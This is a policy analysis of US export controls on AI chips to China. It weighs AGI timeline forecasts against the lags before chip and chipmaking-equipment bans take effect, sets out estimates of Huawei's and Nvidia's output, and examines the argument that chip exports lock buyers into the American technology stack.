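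Aschenbrenner and AI Futures Project thus both start from a forecast of AGI by 2027 and the observation that American developers leak their ideas, but they reach opposite priorities. Aschenbrenner wanted to stop the leaks, which would make American algorithms worth more than any chip advantage. AI Futures Project expects the leaks to continue through 2028, partly because strict secrecy would drive researchers away, and so regards compute as the advantage America can keep. They disagree about whether AI companies can keep secrets in time, which their shared forecast does not settle.

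AI Futures Project says its conclusion depends on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If that does not happen until the 2030s, it says, China will be in a strong position.

### What officials and analysts took from the essays

The idea of a race to AGI spread more readily in Washington than the prediction that AGI would arrive by 2027. According to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but the similarity does not prove that the commission got the idea from him. The commission was also proposing to build AGI faster, which is a different policy from denying China chips.

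An unnamed US official echoed the essays' reasoning most clearly in January 2025, telling the Financial Times that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts". The official gave no date for AGI, but a lead of that size makes every minute count only if something decisive is about to happen. The newsletter Programmable Mutter, which quotes the remark beside the Amodei and Pottinger op-ed, called this the diffusion rule's "bet on AGI". It argued that if the bet was wrong, any advantage would probably matter less and fade sooner.

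Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, were more cautious about timing. They wrote in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, published in TIME, that researchers thought human-level AI possible "within the next decade". The analysts still considered the American lead precarious and complained that China was evading the controls and stealing secrets, a case that holds even if Amodei's forecast is wrong by several years.

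Congress has also heard the opposite view. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI but wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government. He supported controls, both to keep American technology out of China's military and to preserve an edge in frontier models, but called them "only partial solutions". If only compute and a race to AGI mattered, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

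Chhabra gave senators a deadline, the end of Trump's term, but he was speaking for Anthropic. He had previously worked on Biden's National Security Council. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a hostile op-ed, names him and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide, among several Biden officials who joined Anthropic's leadership. Some of the agreement between Anthropic and the officials who tightened the controls may therefore reflect the company's hiring more than the persuasiveness of its essays.

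The Trump administration took up only part of the argument. When it published its AI action plan in July 2025, Anthropic said many of the recommendations matched its own advice. Strict export controls were not among them, and Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* calls such controls a crucial next step. By the end of the year, Trump had approved sales of the H200 chip to China. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and counts looser export controls among the developments Aschenbrenner did not expect.

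### From task lengths to a ban on Blackwell

An article in The American Conservative from November 2025 shows how the argument works without an insider's prediction. Trump had just said in a television interview that the most advanced chips would stay in the United States. The writer welcomed this, and argued as follows:

1. The length of the tasks AI can perform doubles every four to seven months.
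2. Within a year, the chips that now run chatbots will therefore run "armies of autonomous AI engineers and scientists".
3. Research, productivity and cyberweapons will all advance much faster, so a country's power will increasingly depend on its share of the world's AI chips.
4. China is building electricity supply faster than America, so without the controls it could overtake.
5. Washington should therefore keep Blackwell chips from China, including the reduced B30A. The B30A is half a B300 at half the price, so Chinese companies could simply buy two.

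Outsiders can check the first step. For the best-known measure, the research group METR ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, or eightfold if it doubles every four months. At those rates, if models could handle two-hour tasks in November 2025, they would handle tasks of roughly seven to 16 hours a year later.

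That is impressive, but a system that completes one or two days' work half the time is not yet an autonomous scientist. The forecast also assumes that reliability will rise and that success on well-defined test tasks carries over to open-ended research. The writer defends neither assumption. The schedule also left little room for delay, since two months later even Amodei thought AI might be one to two years from building its own successor.

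The argument also supports broader restrictions than the writer asks for. If power depends on the total amount of compute, a large number of H200s should worry him nearly as much as a smaller number of Blackwells. Trump allowed H200 sales the following month and left the presumption of denial on Blackwell in place. That distinction makes sense if the goal is to withhold the newest product, but the task-length argument gives little reason for it.

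### Has the date kept moving?

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. Four months later, his company was writing about 2028. The table compares the main predictions.

| Published | Source | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | 2027 | AI that does an AI researcher's work ("strikingly plausible") |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger | By 2027 | AI smarter than Nobel winners in most scientific fields ("likely") |
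| March 2025 | Anthropic | Late 2026 or 2027 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel winners ("could emerge as soon as") |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | 2027–2028 | The crucial period in which AI rapidly improves AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 2028 | Transformative AI ("we expect" it "to have arrived") |

Critics can fairly say that the predicted date for AGI is moving back. When the op-ed appeared, the end of 2027 was 36 months away. When Anthropic published its paper 16 months later, the end of 2028 was nearly 32 months away, only about four months closer. If the date kept slipping at that rate, AGI would arrive around 2036. Two predictions are far too few to establish a trend, but a delay that long would matter. The case for denying China chips depends on AGI arriving before China can make enough of its own, and Amodei and Pottinger said only that catching up would probably take China "years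 if not decades".

Some of the slip may be due to wording, since Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived in 2028, which allows for an arrival in 2027. As of December 2026, none of the forecasts in the table has clearly been proved wrong, because they all run at least into 2027. But the early end of Anthropic's range has passed, and in September Amodei was still describing critical capabilities as yet to come.

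Believers in short timelines reply that progress has been fast even if the predicted date was too early. If task lengths doubled every four to seven months, they grew five- to 16-fold in the 16 months between the op-ed and the paper. Anthropic also reports that its model Mythos Preview helped Firefox fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. This is a company's account of its own product, but the number of bugs fixed is a concrete result. Such evidence makes a distant AGI less likely, but it doesn't show whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2030, because nobody has established what task length or bug count would amount to AGI.

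The *AI 2027* scenario also put China six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to what Chan told Congress: that the best Chinese models trailed by several months or more. But it predicted nationalisation in the same period, which does not fit his description of a Chinese government more interested in using AI than in racing to AGI.

### Who gains from the prediction

Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, because their models would probably be worse or more expensive to run. As a large buyer, Anthropic might also get more chips itself under the GAIN AI Act, which the American Conservative article supports. The bill would give American companies first refusal on chips bound for China when supplies are short. The prediction also has commercial value, since investors will pay more for a company they think is two years from AGI.

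After Anthropic defended the diffusion rule and called for tighter controls in 2025, Fortune reported that Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute, since it stood to lose sales under the rule. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his essay's thesis.

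Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists quoted in Programmable Mutter, argue that industry leaders have a poor record of predicting AI and tend to say what suits their business. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, similarly compares Anthropic's confidence to religious faith and objects that the company appeals to knowledge outsiders do not have. Insiders may well know more, since they see models months before the public does. But they know most about the next model, while the case for denying chips depends on what happens several models later.

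AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models or chips, and it supports enforcing export controls at least as strongly as Anthropic does. So the argument can persuade people who would not profit from it. But the group is only a partly independent check on the 2027 date, because its lead author formed many of his views while working at OpenAI.

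## How long a chip ban takes to work, and how long it lasts

Even if AGI arrives in 2027, a chip ban will help the United States only if it has held back Chinese developers by then. A ban takes time to affect AI models, because developers can keep using the chips they already have. It also stops being effective once China can make the missing chips itself. A ban therefore matters most if AGI arrives after the ban starts to affect models but before China can replace the chips.

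### Chips take a year or two, factories much longer

In 2025 a writer on AI policy started an online debate by arguing that chip policy matters little on any timeline. If AI takes off soon, the writer argued, it will run on chips from factories that already exist, and new policies on factories and power supply cannot change much before 2028. If AI develops gradually, the gains will go to whoever uses it most, wherever the chips come from. The writer also argued that a ban works like a tax: it raises the price of chips in China but cannot keep them out while smuggling is profitable. Even chips a quarter as efficient as the best, the writer added, would be worth running where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. That calculation leaves out the price of the chips, which Aschenbrenner estimates at more than half the cost of a data centre.

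A researcher who had studied Chinese chipmaking replied that a ban on chips and a ban on the machines that make them take very different amounts of time to work. The researcher estimated that a developer needs six to 12 months to buy and install chips, then six to 18 months to build a model on them. That totals one to two and a half years, which the researcher rounded to one or two. A ban affects inference sooner, because a newly installed chip can run an existing model immediately.

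Controls on chipmaking machines take years longer to work because they first have to limit what factories can produce. The researcher thought that machine controls introduced in 2025 would start to reduce chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030.

Another participant, who works on chip export policy, objected to dividing the future into "short" and "long" timelines. They thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, which leaves a decade in which controls could matter, even if they were imperfect. Western sanctions forced Russia to sell its oil for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price, though they did not stop the sales. With ten times China's compute, America could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good.

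The writer conceded the dates for both kinds of control and agreed that chip export controls would probably matter. But the writer still thought machine controls that start to work in 2030 would be too late for anyone who expects AI to take off by then. The writer also expected people to get round much of a chip ban through smuggling and foreign data centres, and ended up unsure overall.

These lags are one person's judgement, but the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) allow a rough check. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside a processor to feed it data quickly. The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the rule took effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation in San Francisco, expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. On that estimate, the restrictions take between one and two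 years to begin limiting chip production, and longer to affect models. L is longer when buyers see a ban coming, because they can stockpile before it takes effect.

L is the time a change in policy takes to work. The controls of October 2022 and October 2023 have had more than three years to work and already limit what Chinese developers can train.

### What holds back Chinese chipmakers

S depends mostly on Huawei and its suppliers. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors without the machines that its foreign rivals use to print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes these machines, and export restrictions have kept them out of China since 2019. Washington has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict other critical chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

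SMIC uses older machines and prints a single layer of a chip in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI does not expect China to have advanced machines of its own until after 2030.

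SMIC can still make many processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei had all that capacity, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that China can make itself. Those chips are suited to one stage of inference, processing the user's prompt. The rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

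China's largest memory maker, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 by 2028. *Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, puts the quality of Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. The gap in quantity matters more than this disagreement. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and still 11 times as much in 2028.

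Nvidia is also improving its chips faster, so its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from 2.7-fold to ninefold over the same two years. Multiplying the two gaps gives a total gap of nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. Huawei's output would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone.

### Four percent, 11-fold and other estimates

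In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei's computing power is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That scenario has Huawei making 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, double his central estimate, and he multiplies those numbers by each chip's advertised performance. His central estimate gives Huawei under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. Anthropic repeats the high figures as a plain forecast, though they are less favourable to its own argument than his central estimate.

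Epoch AI reached a similar figure using memory supplies. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it, and gets 880,000 for Huawei in 2026 against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range.

Huawei has since brought its plans forward. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), it will release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters early, but that Huawei admits it can't meet demand. McGuire had assumed that Huawei would make only the older Ascend 950 in 2027. If all 4 million chips in his high scenario were 960s with twice the computing power of the 950, Huawei's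 share would be about 4 percent instead of 2. The actual effect should be smaller, because Huawei cannot switch all its production at once and will still be short of memory.

Other 2026 estimates are lower. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June, David Feith cited an IFP estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1 percent, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips, half the total that Epoch AI expects.

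All these percentages compare what companies produce. They don't measure how much compute each country can use, because Nvidia sells its chips around the world and Chinese developers also use foreign chips, including smuggled and rented ones. The 11-fold American advantage that Anthropic cites is an estimate of the compute that the two countries could use after Washington tightened the controls. It comes from a study that Anthropic doesn't name in its text.

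A later IFP study put America's advantage in training compute at about 16-fold, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October 2026. The gap should be smaller before any tightening than after it, so the two studies probably count different things. The IFP study also estimated that China had access to compute equal to 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from American-designed chips.

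ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated only about 2.8 million, based on how much compute China's AI services need. A colleague had just reached 2.7 million by counting chips. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the analyst behind the 2.8 million figure already knew the colleague's result and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
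|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | Output of Huawei and Nvidia | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, central estimate | Output of Huawei and Nvidia | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | Output of Huawei and Nvidia | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Output of Huawei and Nvidia | About 1% in 2028 |
| IFP, cited by Feith | Output of Huawei and the United States | 1–2% in 2026 |
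| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute available to each country after tighter controls | About 11-fold US lead |
| IFP, reported by ServerNews | Compute available for training in each country | About 16-fold US lead |

McGuire and IFP both favour the controls, but Huawei, an ambitious company with little reason to invent a shortage, also confirms it. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China and has no plans to expand abroad for now, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports.

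The compute gap also depends on which chips the United States lets China buy. IFP estimated that if China received no American chips, legally or through smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, that advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on the number format developers use. The lowest figure assumes very large sales.

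### When could China replace the missing chips?

How long a chip ban stays effective depends on how many chips China needs. In Amodei's scenario of two rival AI powers, China needs only millions of chips, while Anthropic's argument about a compounding lead depends on how much compute China has relative to the United States. China could get millions of chips years before it matched American compute.

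Two million of the chips Nvidia is selling in 2026 are equivalent to about 7.8 million H100s, by Epoch AI's figures. Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM. But Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, in an optimistic scenario where China's memory makers have expanded enormously. That would be enough for Amodei's "millions of chips", but only if Huawei's customers pooled a large share of them.

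The same output would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, two years earlier, so parity is much further away. Amodei's 2025 guess of 10 to 15 years implies 2035–2040, and the participant in the online debate who works on export policy also expected China to catch up significantly only after 2035. No published model of chip production supports either date. Epoch AI's calculations stop at 2030, and after that, much depends on whether China learns to build EUV machines or finds a way to do without them.

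So S is about 2030 at the earliest if China needs a fixed number of chips, and probably 2035 or later if it has to match America.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents of the ban argue that it brings S forward by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. This is plausible for controls on chips, but controls on chipmaking machines delay S by making it harder for Huawei's suppliers to expand. Washington has used both since 2022, so their effects are hard to separate.

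The best evidence for acceleration comes from 2025, when Washington stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China. Beijing responded by pressing companies to switch to domestic chips, according to ServerNews. Xu now says Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though this is Huawei's own estimate. He acknowledges that they are less powerful but says customers can count on getting them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China trying to localise nearly every part of its chip supply chain under American controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that one senior official now heads both a central science and technology body and the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies".

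Huawei's software may benefit most from extra customers. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But every developer who has to use Ascend finds faults that Huawei can then fix. DeepSeek has since released tools that make the chips easier for others to use. Epoch AI thinks this process could make Huawei's chips more useful than their specifications suggest, but says it is still at an early stage.

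The controls have also pushed Huawei towards a new design. Because SMIC can't make smaller transistors, Huawei stacks two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first phone chip built this way is in mass production and packs transistors 53.5 percent more densely, according to company figures in *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

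AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of phone-sized dies come out without defects, only about 12 percent of dies the size of a large AI chip will. A working stack needs two good dies, so about 1 percent of untested stacks would work. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers.

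There are good reasons to doubt that the chip ban has brought S forward by much. Anthropic correctly points out that China started its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the controls. China was also already spending heavily. The industry association SEMI expected it to buy $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than half as much as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Spending has not solved the hardest problems. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's best-known maker of lithography machines, had worked on these machines for 23 years by 2025 and still had almost no market share.

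Extra demand cannot do much to raise Huawei's output while the company is short of memory and cannot supply its existing customers. Higher profits may pay for new factories, but those would open years later. IFP concludes that selling Hopper chips would do little to slow China's domestic industry. Beijing's own limits on imports make that more likely, since they would protect Huawei even if Washington lifted the ban entirely.

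Sales would also give Chinese developers compute much sooner than a faster chip industry could. McGuire estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would provide more compute than its own industry could produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029. To backfire by 2030, the ban would have to speed up Chinese production enough to replace those chips within a few years, and nothing in Huawei's output so far suggests a jump of that size. Over 12 years the comparison is much less clear, because chips sold in 2026 will be obsolete by then while new factories will still be running.

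### AGI in 2027, 2030 and 2038

The table applies these estimates to new controls that begin in December 2026.

| AGI arrives in | New ban on chips | New controls on chipmaking machines | China's own chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Too late for nearly all training, but could limit inference | No effect yet | A few percent of Nvidia's output |
| 2030 | In full effect | Probably a year or two too late | Possibly millions of chips, but far from parity |
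| 2038 | Weak if China has caught up | Could decide whether China has caught up | Parity is possible |

If AGI arrives in 2027, a new chip ban would come almost too late. A developer who loses access to chips in December 2026 would otherwise have installed them between June and December 2027 and finished training a model on them between December 2027 and June 2029. For the same reason, selling more chips now would do little for Chinese training in 2027. Either decision could still affect how many copies of an AI system China can run by the end of 2027, particularly if Beijing admits the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. On this timeline, the controls Washington imposed in 2022 and 2023 matter most.

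The case for a new ban is much stronger if AGI arrives in 2030. Even on the slow estimate, the lag would be over by the middle of 2029, when China would still be far from matching American production. But the ban may need to work by the time AI begins to speed up AI research, which could come well before AGI. If that happens in 2028, the ban might affect only some Chinese models in time. The ban would also be less valuable if China needs only a few million chips and Epoch AI's optimistic scenario comes true.

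If AGI arrives in 2038, China may already have had its own chip supply for several years, but the researcher who estimated the lags expects export controls to affect Chinese access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. Much depends on whether China can mass-produce advanced chips by 2038. The US can influence that more by restricting chipmaking machines than by withholding chips that will be 12 years old by then.

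## How selling chips is meant to lock in the American technology stack

People who favour wide chip sales expect Huawei to eventually win the customers that American companies turn away under a ban, though it cannot serve many of them yet. They think customers who build on one company's chips tend to stay with that company, so they want American companies to reach them first.

### From CUDA to Huawei

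The argument starts with CUDA, the software that programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. Splitting a calculation among a chip's thousands of small processors is difficult, and CUDA gives programmers a language for doing it and a large stock of ready-made routines. Nvidia makes it only for its own chips. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Developers learn CUDA because most of the AI chips they can get are Nvidia's.
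2. They write code and tools for it, which later developers build on.
3. Switching to another company's chips grows costly, because a developer has to rewrite and retest all that code.
4. Customers therefore keep buying from Nvidia, and their money pays for the next chip.
5. A buyer that Washington turns away goes to Huawei. Its money pays for Huawei's next chip, and its programmers improve Huawei's software until other customers find it good enough too.

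Huang defended this view in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to The Transcript Desk's summary, *Jensen Huang*, he thinks Nvidia's real protection against competitors is the tools and programmers around CUDA, and that American policy risks conceding developers and standards to China.

His main example, in the excerpt *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), was the day DeepSeek releases a model on Huawei's chips first, which he called "a horrible outcome for our nation". Patel objected that DeepSeek's models can run on anyone's chips and asked why that would change. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimise a model for Huawei's design. DeepSeek gives its models away, so a company far outside China, in Jakarta or Lagos for example, that wanted to run such a model would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware.

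David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser in 2025, who had left the post by June 2026, made the same argument mainly about other countries. In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said that if America restricted sales to the world too tightly, it would one day find that "Huawei is everywhere" and ask why it had not locked in the market while it could.

### The AI Action Plan and the exports programme

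The Trump administration made this argument official policy in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, it urged companies to sell the full stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards so that other countries would not adopt a rival's stack, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*.

Trump signed an executive order on 23 July to create the American AI Exports Program. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up the programme and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group proposes a complete package, names its target countries and lists the federal help it wants. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes packages that include chips, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for hospitals, schools or farms. The groups that Commerce selects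 get priority access to federal support, which, according to PolicyRisk, includes direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

Selling a package should create more dependence than selling chips alone, because a ministry that has trained its staff on an American model and built its records system around it has more to lose by switching.

The administration's plan was to sell chips widely outside China but not to China. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the programme's packages would go to "America's friends and allies", and w.media's *Trump expands AI exports, fast-tracks data center buildout under new blueprint* gives Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and Australia as examples. Every package must comply with export controls. The Action Plan also called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries, as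 Feith told Congress, but he said the administration had not done this. Trump went further than his own plan when he allowed H200 sales to China five months after the plan came out.

### AGI soon, or markets settling soon

A person can think chip exports are urgent because AGI is near, or because customers are choosing suppliers now and will be hard to win back later. The second reason does not depend on AGI, and American companies had the same reason to hurry with 5G phone networks.

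Sacks made the claim about customers and rejected the one about AGI. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he said America would regret it "if we don't saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves", and specified that he meant demand outside China. In a 2025 interview on Dailymotion, a speaker who is evidently Sacks said America will have won if the American stack has, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years. If Huawei chips and DeepSeek models have 80 percent, it will have lost, as he thinks it did in 5G.

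In an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote, because they relied on a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind. Instead, he saw that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised. In a podcast a few months later, he suggested that the industry was reconsidering its talk of imminent AGI, according to the summary in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), which also mentions the researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI is at least a decade away.

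Sacks disagrees with Amodei about chip exports because he disagrees about what is coming, and he does not share Amodei's short timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has no reason to adopt Sacks's export policy until they have settled that underlying disagreement.

The August post is better evidence against a take-off than against short timelines, because five companies could stay within months of each other all the way to AGI. Similar scores in 2025 show only that no company had taken a clear lead by then, and Sacks wrote that the situation "could change".

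Huang's view of AI timelines is harder to determine. His case for selling to China is about developers, standards and market share, and it doesn't depend on whether AGI is two years away or 20. According to the summary *Jensen Huang* (2026), he complained in the April interview about a "doomer" culture that discourages people from software careers. This suggests he doesn't expect AI to do nearly all such work by 2030.

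Sriram Krishnan, then senior White House policy adviser on AI, said of the AI race that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process. His definition leaves out AGI. Trump's executive order takes a similarly long view, describing AI as a technology that will shape growth and security "for decades to come" (White House, 2025).

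| Speaker | View of AGI | Reason to hurry | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025 | Rejected a rapid take-off | Huawei will soon compete abroad | Older chips only |
| Huang, 2026 | Argument does not depend on a date | Developers and standards may move to Huawei | Yes, with competitive chips |
| Krishnan, 2025 | Defined the race by market share | Most of the world should use the American stack | Yes, to cut Huawei's revenue |
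| Anthropic, 2026 | Expects transformative AI by 2028 | Infrastructure installed now keeps Chinese companies out | No |

How to judge success also depends on the premise. Sacks's five years end in about 2030. On Amodei's forecast, the critical period would be over by the time the market shares could be measured.

### A version for people who expect AGI by 2030

Near-term AGI would weaken the CUDA argument. Switching is expensive because skilled programmers have to rewrite and tune a lot of code, and AGI could do that work instead. A customer tied to Nvidia by software in 2026 might then be able to switch within a few weeks.

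An advocate of exports who accepts short timelines therefore needs a source of lock-in that is harder to replace than software. Data centres are the best candidate, because a country cannot replace them by rewriting code. AGI will need chips wherever people use it, and countries are deciding now who will build their data centres. Huawei can supply few of them before about 2030. If American companies build most of them first, AGI will run largely on equipment whose suppliers answer to the US government, which can then set terms for its use.

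Anthropic holds roughly this view for the world outside China, so it asks for both export promotion and chip denial in the same paper. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, supported both policies in December 2025 without giving a date for AGI. He backed the SAFE Chips Act, which would require officials, for at least 30 months, to refuse China any chip more powerful than those already permitted. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) quotes him as wanting the next generation of models built at home and the world's infrastructure "built on the American tech stack".

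It is much harder to argue for selling to China while accepting that AGI is near. Huang comes closest. Asked about Anthropic's Mythos, he said that the company had trained it on "a fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane capacity" of a kind abundant in China, according to *YouTube Research* (2026). He added that China has spare energy and empty data centres, so it can link large numbers of weaker chips. He also thought that making China an enemy was a poor way to make the world safe. If he is right, China will build such models anyway, and America can at least get them to run on American hardware.

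Selling chips can make Chinese developers depend on Nvidia only if China is short of chips, and in that case every sale also helps them build AGI sooner. If China has plenty of its own, selling it more does little harm but gives Washington no hold over its developers. The evidence favours a shortage. Huawei cannot meet demand, and IFP expected most of the computing power available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, so much of the capacity that Huang calls abundant comes from Nvidia itself.

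Sacks proposed a compromise in which the US would sell China a "deprecated" chip, good enough to keep Chinese developers using CUDA but too weak to help them much at the frontier. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he applied the word to the H20. In December 2025, however, Huang told reporters that America "can't degrade the chips that we sell to China" because China won't accept them (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). If Huang is right, China wouldn't buy the chips Sacks proposed selling.

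### How hard is it to leave Nvidia?

Rewriting software costs a company roughly the same whether it then buys 1,000 chips or 100,000, while the savings from cheaper chips grow with the number it buys. If moving off CUDA cost $50 million and the alternative chips were 20 percent cheaper, switching would save money for any company that would otherwise spend more than $250 million on chips. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold in general, so CUDA locks in a university laboratory much more strongly than a frontier developer.

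American Action Forum, using figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 67 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with Google's chips at 18 percent and Amazon's at 11. Neither Google's chips nor Amazon's run CUDA, so nearly 30 percent of capacity was already outside the supposed lock-in, almost all of it through companies large enough to design their own hardware. Those chips are still American, which is what matters to Washington, but they show that a buyer with as much money as the Chinese government can stop relying on CUDA.

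Leaving the American stack is still difficult, and the best-known example is DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Switching is easier for inference than for training, because running a finished model requires far less specialised code. Patel's point that DeepSeek's models already run on many chips is strongest for inference, and most customers outside the big laboratories buy chips for that purpose.

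A country can also use one layer of the American stack without the others. According to Lawfare, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model that Alibaba gives away. Both countries had access to American chips. Under Krishnan's proposed measure, it is unclear whether a token from a Qwen-based model on an Nvidia chip counts for America or for China.

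Nvidia has no reason to object when Chinese models run well on its chips. In December 2025 it advertised a tenfold speed gain for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on its Blackwell servers. Huang told Patel that a model running best on American technology was good news, whoever had built it. But Amodei had argued at the Axios event where Krishnan spoke that American chips, even older ones, improve Chinese models, which then take customers from American models. Both can be right, because Huang sells chips and Amodei sells models that compete with the Chinese ones.

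### Allied, Gulf and Chinese buyers

Allies such as Japan and Australia are the least likely to turn to Huawei, so promoting chip exports to them does little to hold Huawei back. The risk is also small, provided that the buyers don't rent their chips to Chinese companies. American companies are more likely to lose customers there to Chinese models than to Chinese chips, since any company can download Qwen.

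The argument is strongest for countries that have money and would deal with either the United States or China. Sacks thought the Biden administration made a major mistake by limiting sales to the Gulf states, because a country that cannot buy the American stack will "turn to China and adopt the Chinese tech stack". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that countries limited by the diffusion rule would lean towards open-source AI and leave China as the effective leader of an alternative stack.

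If Washington had refused to sell chips to a Gulf state in 2026, that state could not have bought the same capacity from Huawei, which produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia and is not expanding abroad for now. Sacks had warned in mid-2025 that Huawei would start exporting before it caught up technically. The delay suggests that America has longer to win these customers than he feared, perhaps until the end of the decade, and could use some of that time to negotiate conditions.

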